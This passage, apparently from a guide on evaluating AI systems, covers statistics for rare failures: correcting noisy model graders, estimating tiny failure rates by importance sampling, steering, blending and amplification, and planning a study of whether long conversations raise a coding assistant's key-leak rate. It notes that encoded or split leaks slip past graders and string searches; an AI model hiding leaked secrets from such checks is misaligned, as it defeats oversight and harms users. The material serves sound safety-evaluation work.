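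Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that such negative estimates are common. They are often reported as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used a model to find similar pairs among reviews of 82 scientific papers. The corrected rate was set to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. That 3.2% is the model's estimated false-positive rate, based on only 3 false positives in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero therefore needs an upper bound, just as a test with no failures does.

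Testers usually estimate Se and f from a calibration set, a group of trials with known labels. If it contains m₁ failures and m₀ clean trials, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (Se − f)²

When failures are rare, the factor p² makes the middle term negligible, and the last term can be the largest. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

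Suppose the engineers grade 10,000 short conversations and estimate f from 1,000 tasks known to be clean. The standard error of the corrected leak rate is 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself. Having the model grade more tasks would barely reduce this error. Reducing it to 0.02 points would take about 155,000 tasks known to be clean, even if the model graded an unlimited number of others. People who checked that many ordinary tasks by hand would find about 155 leaks, so they would not need the model.

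The formula also relies on a normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes the poor performance of Rogan and Gladen's interval to this approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one artificial correct label and one artificial error to each calibration group. In their simulations, it contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but the lowest nonzero failure rate they tried was 5%. With 1,000 clean calibration tasks, the artificial error alone raises the estimate of f by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the leak rate itself.

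### When model grades are worth correcting

Anyone with enough human labels to calibrate a model grader could also estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting the model's grades gives an estimate with lower variance than using only the human labels, assuming that model grades are free and unlimited. For rare failures, their condition reduces to roughly f < p·Se·(2Se − 1), where f is the grader's false-positive rate, p is the failure rate and Se is the grader's sensitivity. At a leak rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.07%. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

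Prediction-powered inference, another kind of correction, takes the flag rate and subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and human labels on a calibration sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

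With the 0.5% false-positive rate, these methods help the engineers little, according to Chen and colleagues' formulas. Even with unlimited model grades, the Rogan-Gladen correction has 6.3 times the variance of using the human labels alone, and prediction-powered inference has 5.1 times. PPI++ with the best weight reduces the variance by only 14%, though the reduction would be 81% if the false-positive rate were 0.01%.

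Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference also requires the calibration sample to have the same failure rate as the test. A sample with many planted leaks would bias the estimate unless the engineers reweighted the results. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid with such a sample if the grader's error rates are the same for planted and real leaks.

Two methods from overlapping research teams are designed to get more from a small calibration sample. The first, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a failure rate is below a limit, and makes the test harder to pass when few human labels are available. Its main example uses a limit of 25% and 100 human labels. At a leak rate of 0.1%, 100 random tasks would contain no leaks 90% of the time, and sensitivity could not then be estimated. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation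 may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson limits as a future improvement.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped trials by the grader's confidence. But if the human labels include no failures, the default range for sensitivity is the middle 75% of a uniform prior, which runs from 12.5% to 87.5%. This range would exclude the 90% sensitivity of the engineers' grader.

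A comparison needs separate grading error rates for each arm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. One judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using one calibration for both models could give a confident result in the wrong direction. Checking whether both arms can share a calibration also takes a large sample. To detect a difference between false-positive rates of 0.5% and 0.7% with 80% power, the engineers would need about 24,000 clean tasks in each arm.

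### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

Having people review every flag is usually the better remedy when failures are rare. If the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and reviewers remove every false flag, detecting a tripling takes about 9,600 tasks per arm. The grader would flag about 130 of those 19,200 tasks, and about 35 of the flags would be real leaks. Reading 130 tasks saves the engineers from running more than 23,000 extra tasks in each arm. The reviewers do not have to be perfect, since wrongly confirming 2% of the false flags would add only about two leaks to the count. They should not know which arm a task came from, because the engineers expect more leaks in long conversations.

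Reviewing flags does not find leaks that the grader missed, but the engineers could look for those by auditing a random sample of unflagged tasks. By the rule of three, if an audit of 300 tasks finds no leaks, up to 1% of all unflagged tasks could still contain one, which is ten times the true leak rate. The confirmed flags account for a leak rate of 0.09%, so the grader could be catching as few as 8% of leaks. To show that it catches at least half, the engineers would need to audit about 3,300 unflagged tasks and find no leaks.

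A test with planted leaks takes much less work. If the grader catches all 59 planted leaks, its sensitivity to leaks of that kind is at least 95%. A random audit is still useful because it can reveal a common kind of leak that nobody thought to plant. In the coffee-ordering study, reading every conversation worked well because defects were common.

### Second graders and repeated ratings

A second grader can reduce false flags or missed failures. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and their errors are independent. If the engineers count only tasks that both graders flag, the false-positive rate falls to 0.0025% and sensitivity falls to 81%, so only 3% of the counted tasks are false flags. If they count tasks that either grader flags, sensitivity rises to 99%, but the false-positive rate doubles to about 1%.

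The two graders' errors may not be independent, because the same odd-looking string could mislead both. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false flags, about three-quarters of the flags they agreed on would still be false.

Asking one model to grade the same answer several times adds especially little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's ratings of the same answer was 0.50 to 0.93, even after Zhang and Martinez separated right answers from wrong ones. By the design effect, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81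 independent ones. Across all settings, including a harder set of questions, even an unlimited number of ratings would have been equivalent to at most 3.13 independent ones.

Majority voting adds little when a grader's repeated ratings are highly correlated. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez, a single rating was right about 86% of the time. The majority of ten was right 99.6% of the time with independent ratings, 88.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and no more often than a single rating with a correlation of 0.9. A statistical model estimated the grader's error rates from repeated ratings, assuming the ratings were independent. On real data, its 95% intervals for the rate at which the grader accepted wrong answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings.

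The study covered repeated ratings by one model, so a different kind of grader might do better. If each test uses a known key, a program can search the log for that exact string with almost no false positives, although it would miss a key the assistant split or encoded. To check how much a second grader adds, the engineers can run it on tasks the first one is known to have graded wrongly and count how many errors it repeats.

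## Estimating rates too low to count directly

Suppose a later version of the coding assistant leaks a key in only 1 of 100,000 tasks. Estimating that rate to within 10% by direct testing would take about ten million tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for systems that are right 99.999% of the time. Several research groups have tried to avoid it by measuring failures where they are more common and using the results to estimate the original system's failure rate.

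### Importance sampling

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Importance sampling uses these text probabilities to correct results from a changed model that fails more often.

The engineers run n trials with the changed model and grade each one. For every failing text y, they calculate a weight, p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original model writes y and q(y) is the probability that the changed model does. They then add up the weights of the failures and divide by n. If the changed model writes a text 10,000 times too often, the weight of 1/10,000 cancels this out:

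p = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)], summed over all failing texts

In an idealized case, the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the changed model fails 10% of the time, and the change makes every failing text 10,000 times as likely. A thousand trials then produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The only error comes from chance variation in the number of failures, so the relative standard error is √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. Direct testing would need about 11 million trials for the same precision.

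In practice, some failures become much more likely than others, so the weights vary. Let r be the changed model's failure rate and c the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their average. Then:

relative standard error = √[((1 + c²)/r − 1)/n]

With 1,000 trials and r = 10%, the error rises from 9.5% to 31% if c = 3, and to 100% if c = 10. Long texts tend to have more variable weights, because each weight is the product of every token's ratio.

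### When the changed model misses a kind of failure

Suppose the original model leaks 4 keys per million tasks in plain text and 6 per million in an encoded form. The changed model leaks plain keys in 10% of tasks but encodes them no more often than before. In 1,000 trials, the engineers have only a 0.6% chance of seeing an encoded leak, so they will almost always estimate a total rate of about 4 per million, with a calculated error of about 9.5%, although the true rate is 10 per million.

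In the rare study that includes an encoded leak, the leak has a weight of about 1, so it adds 1/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 100 times too high. Over many studies, these overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is unbiased even though nearly every individual estimate is too low.

Importance sampling formally requires only that the changed model be able to write every failing text the original can, and this one meets that condition. More trials would eventually correct the error, but seeing even a few encoded leaks would take about as many trials as direct testing. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that building a changed model that covers every kind of failure generally requires the information the test is supposed to provide.

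Grading errors can also ruin an estimate. In the idealized case, clean runs have an average weight of about 1.1, so wrongly flagging one would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, more than 100 times the true rate. The engineers should therefore review any flagged run with a large weight.

### Estimating risk across many prompts

Rare failures can come from rare prompts or from rare answers to ordinary prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied rare prompts. It generated prompts at random from fixed recipes, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's most likely next token. The true rates were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times.

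The two importance sampling methods changed the prompts instead of the model. One gave tokens that favored the target output a higher probability at each position. The other altered a prompt one token at a time, which worked better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens mattered more.

They also tried to estimate the rate without finding any prompt that produced the target. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) for each prompt, split them into two uncorrelated parts, and combined parts from different prompts. This gives n² artificial examples from n prompts, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

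Importance sampling did best, recombination came second, and both beat direct sampling. The reference rates came from 4.3 billion direct samples. An event with a rate of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many samples, so the lowest reference rates had a relative error of nearly 50%.

Importance sampling can't work if the search never finds a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Finding a prompt that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate a probability without finding an example, because a search may miss catastrophic behavior.

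Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than the testers tried. They measure each test prompt's failure probability and fit a curve to the ten highest. The curve comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then:

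−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

For example, suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁵, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth, from 5 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another fifth, the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.06% of the time (10^(−3.2)), and the worst of 100,000 about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

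Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. When whole answers were sampled, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. However, with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, the smallest nonzero failure probability that could be measured was 0.2%.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer direction. The forecasts can be too low when a rare group of prompts fails much more often than the rest. If that group makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried training models to have more predictable failures. Their first version often did this by making failures more likely, so they blocked any training signal that would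 raise a task's risk.

### Estimating the failure rate on one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers to a fixed prompt. They create the changed model by steering the original, which means adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They keep the importance weights from varying too much by blending the two models' token probabilities and switching back to the original after the first part of an answer. They choose the settings using a pilot on 10% of the prompts.

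Angell and colleagues tested five open models on harmful requests, and estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with counts from 10,000 direct ones. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. But 10,000 answers can't verify rates much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out prompts whose direct answers included no failures. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 had a 10% chance of being included, and its directly counted rate would then be at least ten times too high. One estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible count could confirm.

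They also found that rewording a question slightly could change the rate enormously. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in a million. The worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself by mixing the two models' scores for each next token. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request and plot the logarithm of that rate against the original model's share of the blend. Where the compliance rate is below 50%, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the original model alone. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share rises from 40% to 50% to 60%, the estimated rate for the original model is 1 in 10 million.

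They chose requests that the model refused in all of 100 runs, then tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. Their method predicted this as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times more runs. The test measured only how well the estimates ranked the requests, so estimates that were all 100 times too low would have scored the same. The method also beat a version of importance sampling that lacked the tuning Angell and colleagues use.

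A reader commenting on Pernice and Aranguri's post pointed out that a blend can miss a kind of failure. Suppose a model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Extending the line would give an insult rate of 1 in a million, one-eleventh of the true rate.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | What the tests covered |
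|---|---|---|---|
| Low-probability estimation, Wu and Hilton | Share of random prompts that lead to a chosen token | The model's weights and the recipe for the prompts | Models with 1, 2 and 4 layers and 8 kinds of prompt |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts, Jones and colleagues | Highest failure probability among many future prompts | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Claude models, with dangerous requests and multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions |
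| Blending two models, Pernice and Aranguri | Failure rate on one prompt | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | Qwen 3 4B, with requests drawn from a set of 200 |
| Steered sampling, Angell and colleagues | Failure rate on one prompt | The model's weights | Five open models, with 313 harmful requests, and two of them with leading questions |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no second model. It repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors unusual texts. The paper uses this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Readability is a graded score, so the search can move toward the rare texts step by step. A yes-or-no label for leaked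 keys would not guide the search until it found a leak.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues designed Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) for developers who have trained a model to avoid a failure and want to know how often it still occurs. It requires access to the model before this training (M) and the model after it (N), including the token probabilities of both.

The first step is to amplify the failure. The training lowered the probability of some tokens and raised that of others, so ALE reverses the change and continues in the same direction:

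ln p_α = ln p_M + α · (ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values should make the failure more common.

The second step is to choose a good value of α at which to measure failures. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate first climbs in a roughly straight line, then levels off as the rate approaches 100%. To find the straight part, Reichherzer and colleagues measure how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from the earlier model's, typically using 128 ungraded runs at each value of α. They convert this distance into a rough failure curve and choose the upper end of its last straight stretch.

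The third step is to estimate the failure rate from 1,024 graded runs at that setting. The share of failures gives one point on the line, and the failures' token probabilities give its slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so its relative growth rate is the average of their relative growth rates, weighted by probability. Suppose only two texts fail. One has a probability of 3%, which grows at a relative rate of 2 per unit of α, and the other has a probability of 1%, which grows at a relative rate of 4. The failure rate then grows at a relative rate of (3 × 2 + 1 × 4)/4 = 2.5.

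More common texts also appear more often among the sampled failures, so a simple average over the sample gives the slope, s. The estimated rate at a lower setting β is:

P(β) ≈ P(α\*) · e^((β − α\*)·s)

In the test with secret-token comparisons, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α\* = 4.5. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so a slope of 1.71 would give it a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. A slope 10% smaller would make the estimate about 2.6 times as high.

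Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from short code expressions and 12 from whole functions. Thirty-seven of the ALE estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Some rates were as low as a few per 100,000. The direct counts have errors too, since some contained only five failures.

ALE mainly reduces the number of runs that need grading. On the short expressions, it needed 14,300 graded runs in total, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a graded pilot. Including the ungraded scan, ALE used 50,200 runs, only about 10% fewer than importance sampling. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate on these expressions, with a typical error of 1.19 compared with 1.36 for ALE. On a set of 32 rates, ALE's typical error was 1.35, compared with 2.11 for fitting a line to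 four amplification settings with the same number of graded runs.

### Where the estimates missed

The two methods differed most on whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For the trained model in one task, importance sampling gave estimates more than 60 times too low, because the amplified sample contained none of the failures found in the direct count. ALE's estimate was 1.3 times the direct count. In another case, a single occurrence of a rare failure in the amplified sample made the importance sampling estimate 11 times too high, the same pattern as with the encoded leak.

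ALE's own worst underestimate was about an eighth (0.12) of the direct count. The task was to convert a data file without running any code hidden in it. All eight failures in the 100,000 direct runs used a safe file reader, so they did not have the security flaw the benchmark was meant to detect. They failed because they did not catch an error that the test required them to handle. Few of the amplified failures were of this kind. ALE's 95% interval, 0.06 to 0.26 times the direct count, excluded the direct count because the calculation could not account for a kind of failure that was missing from the sample.

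On another task, ALE's estimate was five times too high. The remaining two of the four misses were on short expressions.

The results also depend on measuring at the right setting. When Reichherzer and colleagues raised α by one unit for 35 rates, only 6 estimates were within a factor of three. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified runs fail. This rule excluded one task on which ALE's estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after seeing the direct counts for that task, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

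All of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. The derivation also covers prompts drawn at random from a population, which the engineers would need, but the experiments did not test that case.

### Scoring estimates of very different rates

Squared error is a poor measure for comparing estimation methods when true rates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1.2 in 100,000 is 20% too high. If the true rate is 1 in a billion, an estimate of 1 in a million is 1,000 times too high, but its squared error is only about a quarter of the first estimate's.

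A score based on the ratio of the estimate to the true rate avoids this problem. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

Here p is the true rate and p̂ the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, a common result when importance sampling finds no failures. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to known true rates. Testers would not know the true rates, so the methods may score worse in real use.

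Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats the two tenfold errors equally, but it is also undefined at zero. It isn't a proper scoring rule either, so a method can sometimes improve its expected score by reporting something other than its best estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of proper scoring rules that remain finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−a) dt, from p to p̂

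The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and a determines which direction of error costs more. With ε = 0, setting a = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and a = 0 gives half the squared error. To compare errors across rates, the paper also multiplies each loss by p^(a−2). The losses for tenfold errors are then approximately:

| Setting | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
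| a = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| a = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of penalty can change which method performs better. The paper compares Wu and Hilton's recombination method with a new one that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps. (Five steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000.) When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the methods performed almost equally on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A heavier penalty for underestimates makes sense when deciding whether to release the coding assistant. Engineers deciding which of many failures to investigate first might prefer equal penalties.

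### Checking an estimate against direct counts

When a direct test has independent trials and accurate grading, engineers can calculate the error in the estimated rate from the number of failures. In an indirect estimate, the larger error may come from missing a kind of failure or from extrapolating a straight line when the true trend bends. The usual confidence interval accounts for neither, so engineers have to look for these errors by comparing indirect estimates with direct counts where failures are common enough to count.

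They could start with an earlier version of the assistant that leaks about 1 key per 1,000 tasks. A direct count over 20,000 tasks would produce about 20 leaks, enough to expose a large error in the estimate. A good match would still leave some doubt about the later version, because going from a 10% rate to 1 in 100,000 is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as going from 10% to 1 in 1,000. If the line bends steadily, doubling the distance multiplies the logarithm of the error by four, so an estimate off by a factor of 1.5 for the earlier version would be off by a factor of about 5 for the later one.

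The published comparisons are also a small sample. ALE missed by more than a factor of three on 4 of 41 rates, and some of those 41 results share a model, a prompt or a batch of runs. Even if we treat them as independent, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on ALE's miss rate is 21%.

An error of a factor of three may be acceptable for ranking failures or for showing that training reduced a rate a hundredfold, but it is too large to answer the engineers' question about long conversations. If each of the two rates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a true tripling could appear as anything from a threefold decrease to a 27-fold increase.

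A moderately sized direct test of the final version can still catch a serious underestimate. Suppose the estimated leak rate is 1 in 100,000, and the engineers decide to reject that estimate if they see two or more leaks in 30,000 tasks. They have a 3.7% chance of rejecting the estimate if it is correct, and an 80% chance if the true rate is ten times higher.

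## A study planned from start to finish

The engineers want to test whether long conversations triple the rate of leaked keys. They write down the whole plan before the first run because almost every choice in it could change the answer.

### The claim, the trial and the smallest ratio that matters

The engineers begin with the sentence they hope to publish: on tasks like those our users send, placing the task late in a long conversation changes the share of tasks that leak a key. Kaur recommends working out, before running an evaluation, which claims it could support. A looser claim, such as "the assistant is less safe in long conversations", would let them try several definitions of "leak" and "long" and keep whichever gave the lowest p-value. Readers might spot this from an odd, unexplained cutoff in the results, such as "more than 37 messages".

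A trial is one task, from the user's request to the finished code. If the engineers counted leaks per response instead, and tasks in long conversations took three times as many responses, a true tripling of the leak rate per task would appear as a ratio of 1. The engineers draw tasks at random from last month's logs and rebuild each project with a fake key in it. They prepare a short version of each task, which starts with the user's first message, and a long version, in which the task follows 50 messages of earlier work. Preparing a task costs $5 and each run costs 5 cents. Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as on the model, so the plan has to fix all of these.

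Next, the engineers choose the smallest ratio worth detecting. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that this is a judgment about what would matter in practice, and that a pilot can't supply it. The company would limit the length of conversations if long ones tripled the leak rate, but not for a smaller increase, so the target ratio is 3. If the engineers had planned for a tenfold increase instead, they would have used 1,600 tasks per arm. A true tripling would then typically produce two leaks in one arm and five in the other, and the interval for the ratio would be wide enough to include both a halving and a tenfold increase. Even with a target of 3, the study probably won't detect a true ratio of 2, and the report shouldn't describe that result as "no effect".

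### What a small pilot gets wrong

The sample size depends on the baseline rate and on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. Researchers often estimate such numbers from a pilot, but the pilot sizes recommended in medicine are too small for rare failures. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* suggests 60 to 100 subjects for estimating an event rate, but a pilot of 100 coding tasks would find no leaks 90% of the time.

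Even a pilot of 1,000 tasks is too small to estimate the baseline reliably. About one such pilot in twelve finds three or more leaks. Engineers who took 3 per 1,000 as their baseline would plan about 2,900 tasks per arm, and their power to detect a tripling would be about 30% instead of 80%. The baseline arm would have about three leaks instead of the expected nine. Pilots with no leaks give no usable baseline, and the observed rate in the others is 58% too high on average, so studies planned from small pilots tend to be too small.

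The estimate of ρ is worse. Suppose the engineers run 300 tasks ten times each, for $1,650, and the true ρ is 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model, they have a 12% chance of seeing no leaks and a 43% chance of seeing leaks but never more than one on the same task. In the second case, they would estimate ρ at about zero and leave out a correction they need.

Pilots with few clusters are unreliable even when the outcome is common. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average pilot has eight clusters. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a pilot of ten clusters with 50 people each might show only that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. On the math templates, pilots with six source questions mispredicted the spread by between −38% and +20%, compared with −11%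 to +16% for pilots with 15. But Qiu was studying ordinary accuracy, and leaks are rarer. Fifteen coding tasks, run ten times each, would have a 90% chance of producing no leaks.

Borrowing a value for the correlation is also risky. *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* notes that correlations in medical trials are often below 0.03. With ten runs per task, a correlation of 0.03 gives a design effect of 1.27, while the engineers' true value of 0.1 gives 1.9.

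The company's logs are a better source. In 20,000 logged tasks from short conversations, reviewers confirmed 18 leaks among the grader's flags. The grader catches 90% of leaks, so the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.16%. To estimate ρ, the engineers rebuild those 18 tasks and run each one ten more times. This costs about $100, and someone has to read the 180 transcripts. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03. The engineers leave these tasks out of the main study, since tasks chosen because they leaked would inflate the baseline.

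### The size of the study

The ratio formula gives 8,700 independent trials per arm. Correlated runs and missed leaks raise this number.

| Assumption | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, perfect grading | 8,700 |
| Ten runs per task, with ρ = 0.1 in short conversations and 0.3 in long ones | 20,400 |
| The same, with a grader that catches 90% of leaks and reviewers who remove false flags | 22,700 |

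The plan is therefore to run 2,270 tasks, each ten times in each kind of conversation, for about $13,600 plus the cost of reviewing about 310 flags. The number of tasks is cautious because it leaves out the saving from running the same tasks in both arms, which the engineers can't count on until they know that length affects most tasks alike.

If they had ignored the correlation, they would have run only 870 tasks, ten times each. If each arm had its own tasks, an ordinary test would then give a false positive in about 15% of studies where length made no difference, instead of 5%. One warning sign of this mistake is that a few tasks produce most of the leaks, so removing one of those tasks changes the ratio a lot. The signs of skipping the review of flags are similar numbers of flags in both arms and a ratio close to 1.

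### Stopping, testing and reading the result

If the baseline is really 0.06%, 2,270 tasks will be too few, so the engineers base the stopping rule on the number of leaks. At the planned rates they expect 82 confirmed leaks across both arms, so they add tasks in random order until they reach 82 leaks or 3,000 tasks. Because the rule uses only the total, it doesn't favor either arm. If length has no effect, they expect about 27 leaks in each arm by the 3,000th task and an interval for the ratio of roughly 0.5 to 2.1, which would rule out a tripling.

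Stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant would be a mistake, because testing the data at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. A study stopped this way typically ends with a p-value just under 0.05 and a sample size that is hard to justify.

To test the ratio, the engineers can swap the "short" and "long" labels on a random selection of whole tasks. If length makes no difference to any task, the swaps should not systematically change the ratio. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled ratio is at least as far from 1, on the log scale, as the observed one. Card and colleagues use the same kind of test to compare translation systems.

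Suppose the study ends with 22 confirmed leaks in short conversations and 60 in long ones. The ratio is 2.7, and with the planned values of ρ, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 5.8. The engineers can say that long conversations raise the leak rate, but not that the ratio is at least 3, or even 2.

### Adding a second condition

The engineers also suspect that failing tools, such as a search that returns an error, double the leak rate. They could run a second study, but a factorial design tests both conditions at once by running every combination. If the effects multiply, the leak rates are:

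| | Tools work | Tools fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Long conversation | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The table contains two estimates of the effect of length, one from each column, and the engineers average their logarithms. With n trials in each of the four cells, the variance of the average is:

Var = ¼ · (1/n) · (1/0.001 + 1/0.002 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.006) = 500/n

Averaging across the rows instead estimates the effect of failing tools, with the same variance. Before allowing for clustering, the engineers need about 3,250 trials per cell to detect the factor of three and about 8,170 to detect the factor of two.

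The engineers can use the same trials to study both conditions because every trial has both a length and a tool state. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical trial of aspirin and a fish-oil compound for preventing bowel polyps. To judge aspirin, the researchers compared everyone who took it with everyone who didn't, whether or not they also took the compound. With 8,170 trials per cell, the engineers run about 32,700 in total, while two separate studies would need about 66,300.

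*Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* gives the usual rule that the sample size for one two-arm comparison is enough to test both treatments if they have the same target effect and don't interact. The engineers need even fewer trials, because each condition raises the leak rate in half the trials used to test the other.

This saving disappears if one of the conditions has no effect. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, show that the effect of one treatment changes the power to detect the other. If length makes no difference, detecting the factor of two takes 12,250 trials per cell. A study with 8,170 would then have only 63% power, so a careful plan would use the larger number.

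Walter and Belo calculate sample sizes from the combined rates, which here means adding the leaks in each row or column before taking the ratio. This gives smaller cells, about 2,890 and 6,130. Combining gives more weight to the cells with more leaks, which uses the data better when the effects multiply. If the effects don't multiply, the combined ratio mostly reflects the cells where leaks are common.

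### Why interactions need four times as many trials

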